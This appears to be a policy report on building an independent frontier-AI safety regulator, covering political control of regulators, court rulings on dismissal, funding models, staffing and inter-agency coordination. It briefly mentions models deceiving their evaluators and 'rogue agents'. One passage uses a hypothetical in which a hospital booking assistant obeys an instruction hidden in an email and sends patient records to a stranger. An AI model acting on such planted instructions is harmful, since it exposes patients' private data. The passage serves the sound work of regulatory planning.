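Ministers have a legitimate interest in a regulator's general policy, and Britain's Energy Act 2013 is meant to separate that policy from decisions in individual cases. The minister may direct the Office for Nuclear Regulation on how it carries out its functions, and a direction can even modify a function. But the minister may not use this general power to tell the Office how to regulate in a particular case, such as whether to let a reactor restart. The minister has a separate power to give directions in the interests of national security.

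That exception would need tighter wording in an AI act. Unlike a nuclear inspector's work, which mostly concerns pumps, valves and procedures, much of a frontier-AI evaluator's work concerns cyberattacks and weapons, so a minister could describe almost any decision about a model as a matter of national security. The act could require security directions to be written, expire after a few months and be shared confidentially with a legislative committee.

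Publication is a simple safeguard for other directions. Under the Communications Act 2003, British ministers must publish their directions to Ofcom, the communications regulator, unless publication would harm national security or foreign relations. This duty does not stop ministers from applying pressure privately, such as by telephone, so the act that sets up the AI safety body should also state that only written directions bind it.

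### Past and future employers

AI specialists often come from the companies they would regulate. A tester who left OpenAI last year may still own shares in it, and one who hopes to join Anthropic next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. An act can require staff to sell such shares, keep them off cases that involve a recent employer, and restrict what they do after leaving.

These rules need a penalty. For decades, a British committee advised departing ministers and senior officials on their new jobs but could not stop anyone who ignored its advice, and the government abolished it in 2025. The rules also need limits, because many good candidates will not apply if the law bars them from the whole industry for five years after they leave. A two-year ban on representing a developer in dealings with the safety body addresses the worst conflict of interest and still lets a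 former tester return to research.

### A board or a single head

A board with staggered terms is harder to capture than a single head, because a new government cannot replace all its members at once. It is also slower, and its members can blame each other. A board is therefore better suited to writing rules and setting thresholds. A single head should be able to order an emergency halt, which the board must confirm within days.

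### The nuclear treaty and the American regulator

Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, sets a minimum standard for nuclear regulators. Each country must give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator and any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Countries review each other's reports under the convention, but nobody can fine a country that falls short. Japan had already joined when it put its regulator in the industry ministry in 2001. Article 8 also does not specify who may dismiss a regulator, so a regulator that is separate from promoters may still face pressure from a president who favours nuclear energy.

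The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had strong protections on paper. Under the 1974 act that created it, the president appoints five commissioners to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

President Trump began by taking control of the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to send significant regulatory actions to a White House office for review. If the office and the NRC disagree, the president decides, according to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026). In May he issued Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which made facilitating nuclear power part of the NRC's mission and gave the agency at most 18 months to decide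 on a new reactor. It also required the NRC to rewrite its regulations with the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting programme. The shift in mission did not begin with Trump, as the order relied partly on a 2024 act in which Congress had told the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily.

On 13 June 2025 the White House dismissed Chris Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by an email that gave no reason. A spokeswoman said that organisations work better when leaders are "rowing in the same direction", according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that Hanson called the dismissal illegal but did not challenge it. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, resigned that summer. She cited family reasons, but two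 people told Camacho that she left in protest or because she expected to be fired.

How far this changed the NRC's decisions is harder to establish. Three unnamed officials told Camacho that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power. In April 2026 the new chair, Ho Nieh, told Congress that the agency was not under attack (Portuondo, 2026). The public record supports the critics on at least one point. The order directed the NRC to reconsider the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", and in July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove the requirements that implement it. Senators questioned the proposal in a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September. They counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision and asked whether anyone had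 assessed the combined effect on safety. Outsiders now cannot tell whether the NRC's experts would have reached the same view on radiation without the order.

Other changes leave more of the agency's judgement intact. A rule of October 2026 lets applicants reuse safety data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that opponents feared this would bypass civilian oversight, but the NRC replied that it delegates none of its own review. A November rule, described in The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), sets strict completion dates for licensing hearings, in line with the order's deadlines. White House control did not always speed up rulemaking. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, but it was still under White House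 review in February 2026.

Congress had given the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, firmer protection by fixing its duties in statute. Trump could therefore only order the NRC to cut the committee to the legal minimum. Under a rule published in November 2026, the committee keeps the reviews that the NRC considers mandatory. It loses its regular reviews of safety research and its right to propose new rules and receive an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. An AI act that sets up a scientific panel should therefore list the panel's tasks and its right to a reply, because an administration can remove whatever the act leaves to the agency.

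### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Slaughter*

Hanson's dismissal violated the 1974 act as written, but the Supreme Court has since made such protections against dismissal unenforceable for agencies that carry out the law. The US Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president, and as early as 1926, in *Myers v. United States*, the court held that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, even though a statute required it.

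Nine years later, the court made an exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over policy, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for the unpaid salary and won. The court reasoned that the FTC helped Congress and the courts by filling in rules and hearing cases, and so exercised no executive power. Congress relied on this ruling to protect the members of many later commissions.

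Later judgments weakened that reasoning. In 1988 the court acknowledged that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In *Seila Law* (2020), it refused to let Congress protect the consumer finance agency's single director from removal. For the next six years, drafters who wanted removal protection were therefore safer choosing a board than a single head.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. She sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, enforces them in its own proceedings and sues companies, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who exercise that power. The judgment overruled what remained of *Humphrey's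 Executor*, except as it applies to bodies with no executive power.

The majority also argued on democratic grounds that an agency independent of the president is still subject to politics, because Congress gains influence over it, and that voters no longer know whom to blame. This is a serious objection to independence in any country, but it is weaker where the act sets clear objectives and the agency publishes its reasons, because the public can then judge the agency directly.

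The case concerned the FTC, but Justice Sotomayor's dissent lists the NRC among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt, according to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). Jud Mathews, a law professor, goes further and treats the NRC as an ordinary executive agency in The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026). He is very probably right, since the NRC writes binding rules and decides on licences. The Federal Reserve may be an exception because it resembles the early national banks, a history that a new AI regulator lacks. *Slaughter* left the Fed question open, and a second ruling that day, on the dismissal of a Fed governor, turned on the administration's failure to let her argue her case, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

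### What Congress can still give an AI body

Congress can still protect an evaluator that works for Congress. The court said Congress may establish independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and it distinguished gathering information from enforcing the law. An office in the legislative branch could therefore test models by agreement and publish the results, and its head could have firm protection from the president. The office could not write binding rules, fine a developer or halt a model, and it is unclear whether it could force a developer to open a model for testing. An AI investigations board inside CISA, which is in the executive branch, could not count on the same protection, because Sotomayor's list includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and has no regulatory powers.

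Congress can set qualifications and a fixed term for a regulator in the executive branch and require Senate confirmation, but the president can end the term early. Congress can also make a dismissal more public. The president must already give Congress written reasons 30 days before removing an inspector general, an internal watchdog in a federal agency. Trump ignored this rule when he dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. After *Slaughter*, even a duty to give notice may face a challenge.

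A quorum rule, which sets how many members must be in office before a board can act, has its own risks. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, a former chairman of the federal energy regulator warns that each new administration may dismiss the other party's commissioners. A high quorum would discourage this if the president needs the board to approve something, but a president who wants no enforcement could shut the board down by dismissing enough members. For a safety body, a low quorum and a named deputy are safer.

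The staff's legal protection is uncertain. The legal scholar Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that *Slaughter* refers broadly to the president's power over subordinates and mentions no exception for civil servants, although other precedents protect them. Congress should still place testers in the ordinary civil service and require the body to keep their signed findings, so that a later head of the body cannot quietly rewrite them.

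Precise statutory duties may now protect safety better than rules on removing officials. Since 2024, US courts have decided for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, and Mathews expects this to limit what a president can make the Nuclear Regulatory Commission do. If an AI act requires two completed tests before a model is released, a judge can easily see that one is missing. But Mathews warns that courts usually act after the event and are poorly placed to judge technical trade-offs.

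### The European mismatch

The EU AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it does not specify who appoints their heads, for how long, or on what grounds a government may remove them. The standard is therefore looser than the "complete independence" requirement that Hungary was found to have violated, and a serving politician can preside over Spain's AI agency without obviously breaching the Act.

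The AI Office has no comparable guarantee. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which gives the Office some protection from national governments but none from the Commission itself. The Commission can reassign the Office's director and decides whether to fine a developer. The AI Act guarantees independence to an authority that checks recruitment software in one country, but not to the office that supervises OpenAI across the Union. Short of creating an agency, legislators could let a named official open investigations and require commissioners to record on file any instructions they give that official.

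### Industry pressure and the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator protected from ministerial pressure can still depend on the companies it supervises. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that frontier developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Aviation regulators have long dealt with similar gaps in expertise and information by delegating checks to manufacturers. Under US law, the FAA may authorise a manufacturer's employees to confirm on the agency's behalf that a design meets the rules.

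Boeing's 737 MAX included software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In assessing the risk, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. The FAA kept some of the certification work at first, but delegated most of that share to Boeing as the project went on. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the agency. A separate FAA group decided what pilots had to learn. In 2016 it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had made the software much more powerful. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

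A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this, and none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary had concluded that the FAA's delegation system was effective and should continue. The two reports are compatible if delegation works for familiar parts but fails when a design is new and the regulator never learns that it has changed.

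Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Under the act:

- the FAA approves each authorised employee individually and assigns its own specialists to advise them;
- manufacturers face penalties for interfering with these employees' work;
- manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems and later changes to them;
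- the FAA must review assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates work on a new critical feature;
- former FAA safety engineers may not represent a manufacturer before the agency for two years.

An expert panel that the act required reported in February 2024 that Boeing employees could still face retaliation for raising safety concerns.

Developers would choose and pay the FRONTIER Act's private assessors, who could come under similar pressure. Public appointment would reduce it, but the 737 MAX case also shows that assessors need to be able to report directly to the safety body and should repeat their assessments whenever a developer materially changes a model. Repeating assessments matters most, because developers change models far more often than Boeing changes aircraft.

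### Measuring independence

In 2002 the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi adapted an index of central-bank independence to other regulators. His version has 21 items in five groups: the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its regulatory powers. Each item is scored from 0 to 1. On dismissal, for example, an agency scores 1 if nobody can dismiss its head, 0.67 if dismissal is possible only for reasons unrelated to policy, 0.33 if the law has no provision on dismissal, and 0 if the appointer can dismiss the head at will. Gilardi averaged the scores within each group and then averaged the group scores.

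A simplified version with five items shows how far two designs can differ, and how far a statute can differ from present conditions.

| Item | Ministry unit without a statute | NRC, 1974 act as written | NRC, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Length of term | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Dismissal | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Law states independence | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Who besides a court can overturn decisions | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
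| Average | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

A researcher who read only the 1974 act would still give the NRC 0.80. The lower score of 0.54 reflects *Slaughter* and the president's final say on disputed rules. Even that may be too high, because the average gives the rules on dismissal the same weight as a sentence declaring the agency independent.

Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop addressed the weighting problem in 2012. They treated each legal provision like an exam question that tests an underlying ability, and used a statistical model to estimate how informative each one is. Their method also shows how uncertain each agency's score is, and a small gap between two scores may not reflect a real difference.

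Studies disagree on whether legal independence makes regulators independent in practice. In 2007 Martino Maggetti compared European regulators and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. In 2013 Hanretty and Koop found that agencies with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice. In 2015 Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik published a study of about 700 senior appointments to regulators in 16 Western European countries. He found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job where the agency had more formal independence. Politicians who cannot instruct or dismiss a regulator apparently take more care to choose a friendly one. An act that gives the head of an AI body a long, secure term should therefore also require an open competition and a public hearing before the appointment.

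## Paying for the body and staffing it

A minister who cannot dismiss the head of a safety body may still be able to cut its budget. Such a cut can leave the body with its legal powers but too few testers to use them, and nobody has to announce which checks have stopped. The founding act should therefore specify the body's source of funding as well as its powers.

### Four sources of money

An annual appropriation gives the legislature the most control, because legislators can raise, cut or refuse the money every year. Funding can therefore swing widely, as it has for a US fund that modernises federal computer systems. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026), Congress gave the fund $100 million in fiscal 2018, $25 million in each of the next three years and an extra $1 billion in 2021, then took back $100 million in 2024. Such swings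 would do more harm to a safety body than to computer projects, which can be postponed, because testers who lose their jobs will probably go to a developer and stay there.

Appropriations can also protect a programme from cuts by its own department. For fiscal 2026, Congress barred agencies in the Commerce Department's spending bill from moving money or reorganising without permission and required 45 days' notice of staff cuts, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Such rules make it harder for a minister to quietly shrink a testing team, but also harder for the team to shift money into an urgent evaluation.

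In the United States, a multi-year authorisation provides no money, so it is less secure than it sounds. Congress usually funds a programme in two steps. An authorising act sets up the programme and states how much Congress may appropriate for it each year. A separate appropriation act, written by different committees, then supplies the money, and it may supply less than the authorised amount or none at all. The authorisation gives supporters a figure to cite when they argue for funding, but it does little else for the body's autonomy.

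In Britain, by contrast, the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time. Parliament still approves the money each year and the chancellor can revise the budgets, but a team with a three-year budget can offer staff three-year contracts.

A fee pays for a particular service, such as reviewing an application, so fee income grows along with the work it funds. But investigations of undisclosed problems don't begin with an application, so the FRONTIER Act's registration fee would leave them unfunded.

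A levy can also pay for inspections that no company requested. It gives the body the most freedom from yearly budget disputes, if the law lets the body keep and spend the money. But it also makes the body depend on the companies that pay the levy.

A legislature can cut any source of funding. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal cap and without an annual vote in Congress. The Supreme Court upheld this in 2024, but Congress cut the cap by nearly half in 2025.

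### What the AI bodies receive

Four very different figures circulate for CAISI, the US testing centre, and only the smallest is money it has received.

| Amount | Where it appears | Can CAISI spend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Appropriation | Yes |
| $28 million for fiscal 2027 | President's budget request | No, unless Congress appropriates it |
| $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | House Science Committee's bill | No; an authorisation |
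| $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 | June 2026 discussion draft | No; a draft authorisation |

Congress told NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to spend at least $55 million on AI research, including up to $10 million for CAISI. NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026) put the centre's base slightly higher, at $11 million, in *NIST Budget Update*. The budget request would add $17 million for testing commercial models, studying Chinese ones and related work, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

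CAISI has not received the increase. Congress had passed no regular spending bill for fiscal 2027 when the year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). In mid-November, the Commerce Department's spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft. The government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Stopgap laws generally hold agencies near the previous year's funding, which would leave CAISI with about $10 million even if its work has become more urgent.

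Obernolte, who sponsors the Science Committee's bill, thinks its $20 million is too little. In committee, he proposed $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number, according to Roll Call. At a hearing in July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre could use more money. Its funding had by then stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

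Britain spends far more. Its AI Security Institute received £240 million in 2025 and has about £66 million a year, according to Mint's opinion article *AI oversight*. These figures are consistent if the £240 million covers three to four years. The government added £120 million in the October 2026 Budget, but AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* doesn't give the period it covers. The addition would raise annual spending by about 45% if spread over four years, or nearly triple it if spent in one. Britain funds emergency response separately from evaluation. The same Budget gave £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

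Comparisons between the two countries vary with the year and the exchange rate. Mint's figures give the British institute almost nine times CAISI's funding, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives it almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The British institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. If it still has about 250, the staff ratio implies that CAISI has at most about 80 people, and its $10 million comes to about $125,000 per person to cover salaries, travel and computing.

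The EU AI Office started with €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million that Britain gave its institute at launch, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that most of the roughly 40 people in the Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

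Counts made when the Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026 are a little lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the evaluation unit. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico, gives 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports an *additional* 38 people. If all 38 are new recruits, the number of people watching frontier developers has roughly doubled, but the figure is so close to the other two that AP may be describing the existing unit.

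Either number is small for the task. The proposed European digital agency would have at least ten people for each company it supervised in this field, while a unit of 36 has about three. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article, reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission in an open letter to reach 160 staff by 2030. It predicts that enforcement will depend on complaints until then. A regulator that waits for complaints will hear little about models that developers use only internally, because outsiders do not know what those models do.

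Australia committed A$29.9 million to its AI Safety Institute in the National AI Plan of December 2025. A year later the parliamentary committee on AI asked for more funding but named no amount, according to Piper Alderman. The government has not explained who will pay for the planned regulator. Few frontier developers are in Australia, so a levy would need a rule for measuring the Australian business of companies whose laboratories are in California.

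### How medicines and nuclear regulators are paid

Medicines and nuclear regulators get most of their money from the companies they regulate. The shares below are approximate and vary slightly from year to year.

| Regulator | Share from industry | Main charges | Who controls spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), human drugs programme | Two-thirds | Application fees and yearly fees on approved drugs | Congress, every year |
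| European Medicines Agency | Nine-tenths | Application fees and yearly fees | The agency's board and the EU's budget authorities |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | 85% | Hourly charges and a yearly fee per reactor | Congress, every year |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | More than nine-tenths | Charges for regulatory work on each site | The Office's board, under a plan that ministers approve |

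In the late 1980s the FDA took around two and a half years on average to approve a new drug, and both patients and companies blamed a shortage of reviewers. In 1992 Congress allowed the agency to charge applicants and spend the money on more staff. In return, the FDA accepted performance targets. It now aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. For new compounds, these periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. The FDA may collect fees only if Congress keeps public funding above a set minimum, which stops Congress from using industry money to replace public money.

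The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers nearly all its costs through fees, except for activities that Congress has excluded. It bills applicants more than $300 for each hour of review, and every operating reactor also pays over $5 million a year. Hourly billing gives applicants a reason to resent reviewers' questions. Congress responded in 2024 by ordering the NRC to charge advanced reactor applicants less than half the normal hourly rate.

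However, the NRC cannot spend the money it recovers until Congress appropriates it. The annual bill that does so was still a draft in November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. A levy that passes through the ordinary budget spares taxpayers the cost but gives the agency little extra autonomy.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has more control, because it collects its charges directly and needs a government grant only for a small part of its work. The European Medicines Agency passes some of its fee income to national agencies, whose experts assess the applications. This arrangement is a useful precedent for a safety body that wants to buy evaluations from another country's institute.

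### Whether fees bias decisions

An applicant pays the FDA on submission, whether or not the agency later approves the drug, so the fee does not buy an approval. The fee system could still bias decisions through its targets for review times, which put pressure on reviewers. The FDA negotiates new targets with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees.

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later examined the FDA as a model for AI, tested the effect of the deadlines in a 2008 New England Journal of Medicine article with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline were several times more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons or to need a serious new warning. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it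 but kept their main conclusion.

That same year, a team led by the economist Tomas Philipson estimated that faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, against at most about 56,000 lost through drugs that companies later withdrew. Both studies can be right, because faster reviews may help patients overall even if reviewers make worse decisions in the final weeks.

The benefit that Philipson's team found will rarely apply to frontier AI, because few people die when a general-purpose model is released a month late. But developers release models often and want short reviews, so the harm that Carpenter and his colleagues found could easily recur. An act that charges for evaluations should therefore keep the fee separate from the deadline, so that the body never loses money by deciding late. If the body has targets for speed, it should also have one for accuracy, such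 as the number of serious weaknesses that outsiders find in a model after the body's testers have finished.

No comparable study isolates the effect of nuclear fees on reactor safety. The political pressure on the NRC since 2025 came from the president, who does not pay those fees. It would therefore be wrong to treat fees as the main threat to a regulator's judgement, or to assume that public funding would protect it.

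### A levy on five developers

New York already plans to charge frontier developers for their own supervision. Its RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models that takes effect on 1 January 2027, provides for an office in the Department of Financial Services. Under the amended act, large frontier developers pay the office's operating costs through a pro rata levy. The department has long funded its supervision of banks and insurers this way, so it has experience calculating and collecting such charges.

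There are fewer frontier developers, though, than banks and insurers, which number in the hundreds. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for approving models before release, explains that the pool is small because training is expensive. The largest training runs cost about $600,000 in 2017 and more than $100 million by 2024. The plan counts the small pool as an advantage because a regulator has fewer models to examine, but it is a weakness for funding.

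Suppose a safety body costs 60 million a year. The state pays 18 million, and five developers pay a levy of 42 million, split in proportion to revenue. The largest developer has 40% of their combined revenue, so it pays 16.8 million, or 28% of the body's budget.

If the largest developer stops offering its models in the country, the remaining four must pay about 67% more for the levy to still raise 42 million, although none of them has grown or become riskier. If their payments stay the same, the body loses 28% of its income. It probably cannot cut its work by as much, because the departed company's models may still reach local users through foreign websites.

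The company could gain influence just by hinting that it might leave. If it mentioned "reviewing our presence" while the body was considering a halt, the body's finance director would think of the 16.8 million shortfall the company's departure would cause. A halt could also reduce the body's income directly, because a developer that cannot sell a model earns less and then owes a smaller share. Calculating shares from average revenue over the previous three years would weaken that link.

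The American nuclear regulator has faced a slower version of this problem. About a dozen reactors closed between 2013 and 2022, which left fewer owners to pay its fixed costs. In a 2019 act, Congress capped the yearly fee per reactor, which limited how far fees could rise for the remaining owners.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 16.8 million replaces the lost income for one year | A 5% surcharge on the levy raises 2.1 million a year, so the reserve takes eight years to build |
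| State guarantee | The treasury pays the missing 16.8 million until the body sets new shares | Worthless in a crisis if the legislature must first vote the money |
| Payment through the treasury | The state collects the levy and gives the body 60 million whatever it collects | The body depends on the yearly budget again |
| Cap of 25% on one company's share | The largest company pays 10.5 million, and its exit costs the body 17.5% of its income | The other four pay 25% more even if nobody leaves |

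A guarantee is the best protection if the act itself authorises the payment. It should last about two years, which gives the legislature time to decide whether it wants a smaller body or higher charges. A reserve of three or four months' spending would cover late payments. Payment through the treasury suits countries with dependable multi-year budgets, but in the United States it would leave the body waiting for the same stopgap funding laws as CAISI.

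The legislation should also include two clauses that add almost no cost. The first should require a developer that disputes its share to pay first and claim a refund afterwards, because a lawsuit could otherwise hold up the body's funding for years. The second should send fines to the treasury, so that nobody can accuse the body of fining companies to fund itself.

### Pay, hiring speed and nationality

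A safety body competes for staff with the companies it examines. Technical workers at the leading developers can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. In 2025 the AI Office advertised jobs at between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer, although EU staff pay little tax. Few governments could match the developers' pay, and a body that tried would have to justify to the legislature paying testers several times the prime minister's salary.

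Britain has narrowed the pay gap with industry but not closed it. In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised technical posts with total pay of about £65,000 to £145,000. It kept civil-service base salaries and added a technical allowance, which at senior grades was about as large as the salary. Such an allowance lets one unit pay more without changing pay scales across the civil service. A statutory body could set its own pay, but the act should require it to publish the ranges.

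The AI Office's difficulties are only partly financial. Transformer found that hiring took several months and that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The Office can recruit only EU citizens, and people familiar with its hiring described pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, though probably no formal rule requires this. Many European specialists have moved to the United States or prefer London and Paris to Brussels. In autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. It reportedly had "more than 140" in mid-2026, which suggests that it fell well short.

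The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, the director of the whole Office, also ran the unit. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal. An administrator may suit a unit that has to build legal cases, but appointing one makes the post of lead scientific adviser more important. Applications for that post closed in December 2024, and it was still vacant the following autumn.

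Britain's institute recruited faster. It can consider applicants of nearly any nationality for many technical posts, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that its founders had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. It is unclear which advantage mattered most, since the institute also had more money, was based in London and offered research work instead of enforcement. A drafter can still copy the powers that require legal authority, to hire non-citizens and to fill specialist posts outside the standard procedure.

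Security clearance limits what an open nationality rule can achieve. British officials usually need about five years' residence for the clearance that gives regular access to secret material, so a researcher who arrives from Toronto may wait years to join a weapons evaluation. The body should separate jobs that require access to secret material from those that do not. Someone without clearance can build testing software or study how models deceive their evaluators while a colleague with clearance handles the classified results.

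American recruitment has other obstacles. The Science Committee's bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it, together with his request for more money. Political approval matters too. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Such a quick dismissal may deter other specialists from leaving well-paid jobs to work there.

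### Secondments and computing

Kratsios told Congress that the government should bring in talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years of public service before they return to industry or research. A body with 80 testers on two-year tours would have to replace about 40 every year, and it would lose whatever those who leave had not written down. A core of permanent staff should therefore keep the testing methods and the case records.

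Secondments from universities or other governments raise fewer conflicts of interest than secondments from developers. If a developer lends a tester, the safety body should pay the salary and apply its usual conflict-of-interest rules. A May 2026 agreement between the British and Australian institutes makes staff exchanges possible, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. For Australia, this could be quicker than training its own specialists, although Britain is unlikely to lend many while it is short of them itself.

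Testers also need computing power. They can test many commercial models remotely, on the developer's machines, but they need hardware the government controls to test models that anyone can download and to run experiments that a developer should not be able to watch. Britain gives its institute priority access to public supercomputers. A smaller country could rent capacity, but the bill would jump whenever several developers released models in the same month, so the body needs permission to carry unspent money into the next year.

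Developers sometimes offer free computing. Under the 2026 Budget, Britain's new biosecurity programme will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The government is putting in £165 million. Such an offer may suit a research programme, but an evaluator that accepted it would rely on two of the companies it tests, and either could decline to renew. The founding act can avoid this dependence by requiring every frontier developer to provide free access for official tests.

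## Dividing work with other regulators and security agencies

Even a well-staffed safety body will share most of its cases with other authorities. Suppose a hospital's booking assistant, built on a frontier model, follows an instruction hidden in an email and sends patient records to a stranger. The data-protection regulator will ask how the records got out, and the medicines regulator will ask whether the assistant counts as a medical device. The cybersecurity agency will look for the same attacker in other hospitals, while the safety body will want to know whether the attack works on every product built on the model. One of those products may answer customers' questions at a bank, which would involve the bank's supervisor. If the stranger works for a foreign government, the case will also concern the intelligence services.

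A legislature can't prevent this by drawing neater boundaries, because each law protects something different. Freeman and Rossi (2012) show in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that such overlaps are normal in American government, from food safety to border security. By Sean Farhang and Miranda Yaver's count, cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, the average US law gives powers to almost three executive agencies. Freeman and Rossi think merging the agencies is rarely the answer, because it can destroy specialised knowledge. Biber (2012) replied that governments will always have to choose how far to combine decisions on different issues.

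### Seven legal tools

Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against confusing overlap with coordination. Two regulators may work together closely or not at all, whether or not their powers overlap. A drafter therefore has to settle who may act and, separately, how the authorities will cooperate. The first three tools in the table settle who may act, and the other four govern cooperation.

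| Tool | What it does | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive competence | Only one authority may act | Everyone knows who is responsible | Nobody can step in if it does nothing |
| Lead authority | Several have powers, but one runs the case | The company has one contact | The others may stop paying attention |
| Concurrent powers | Any of several authorities may act | A second enforcer if the first fails | Duplicate demands, and companies seek out the softer regulator |
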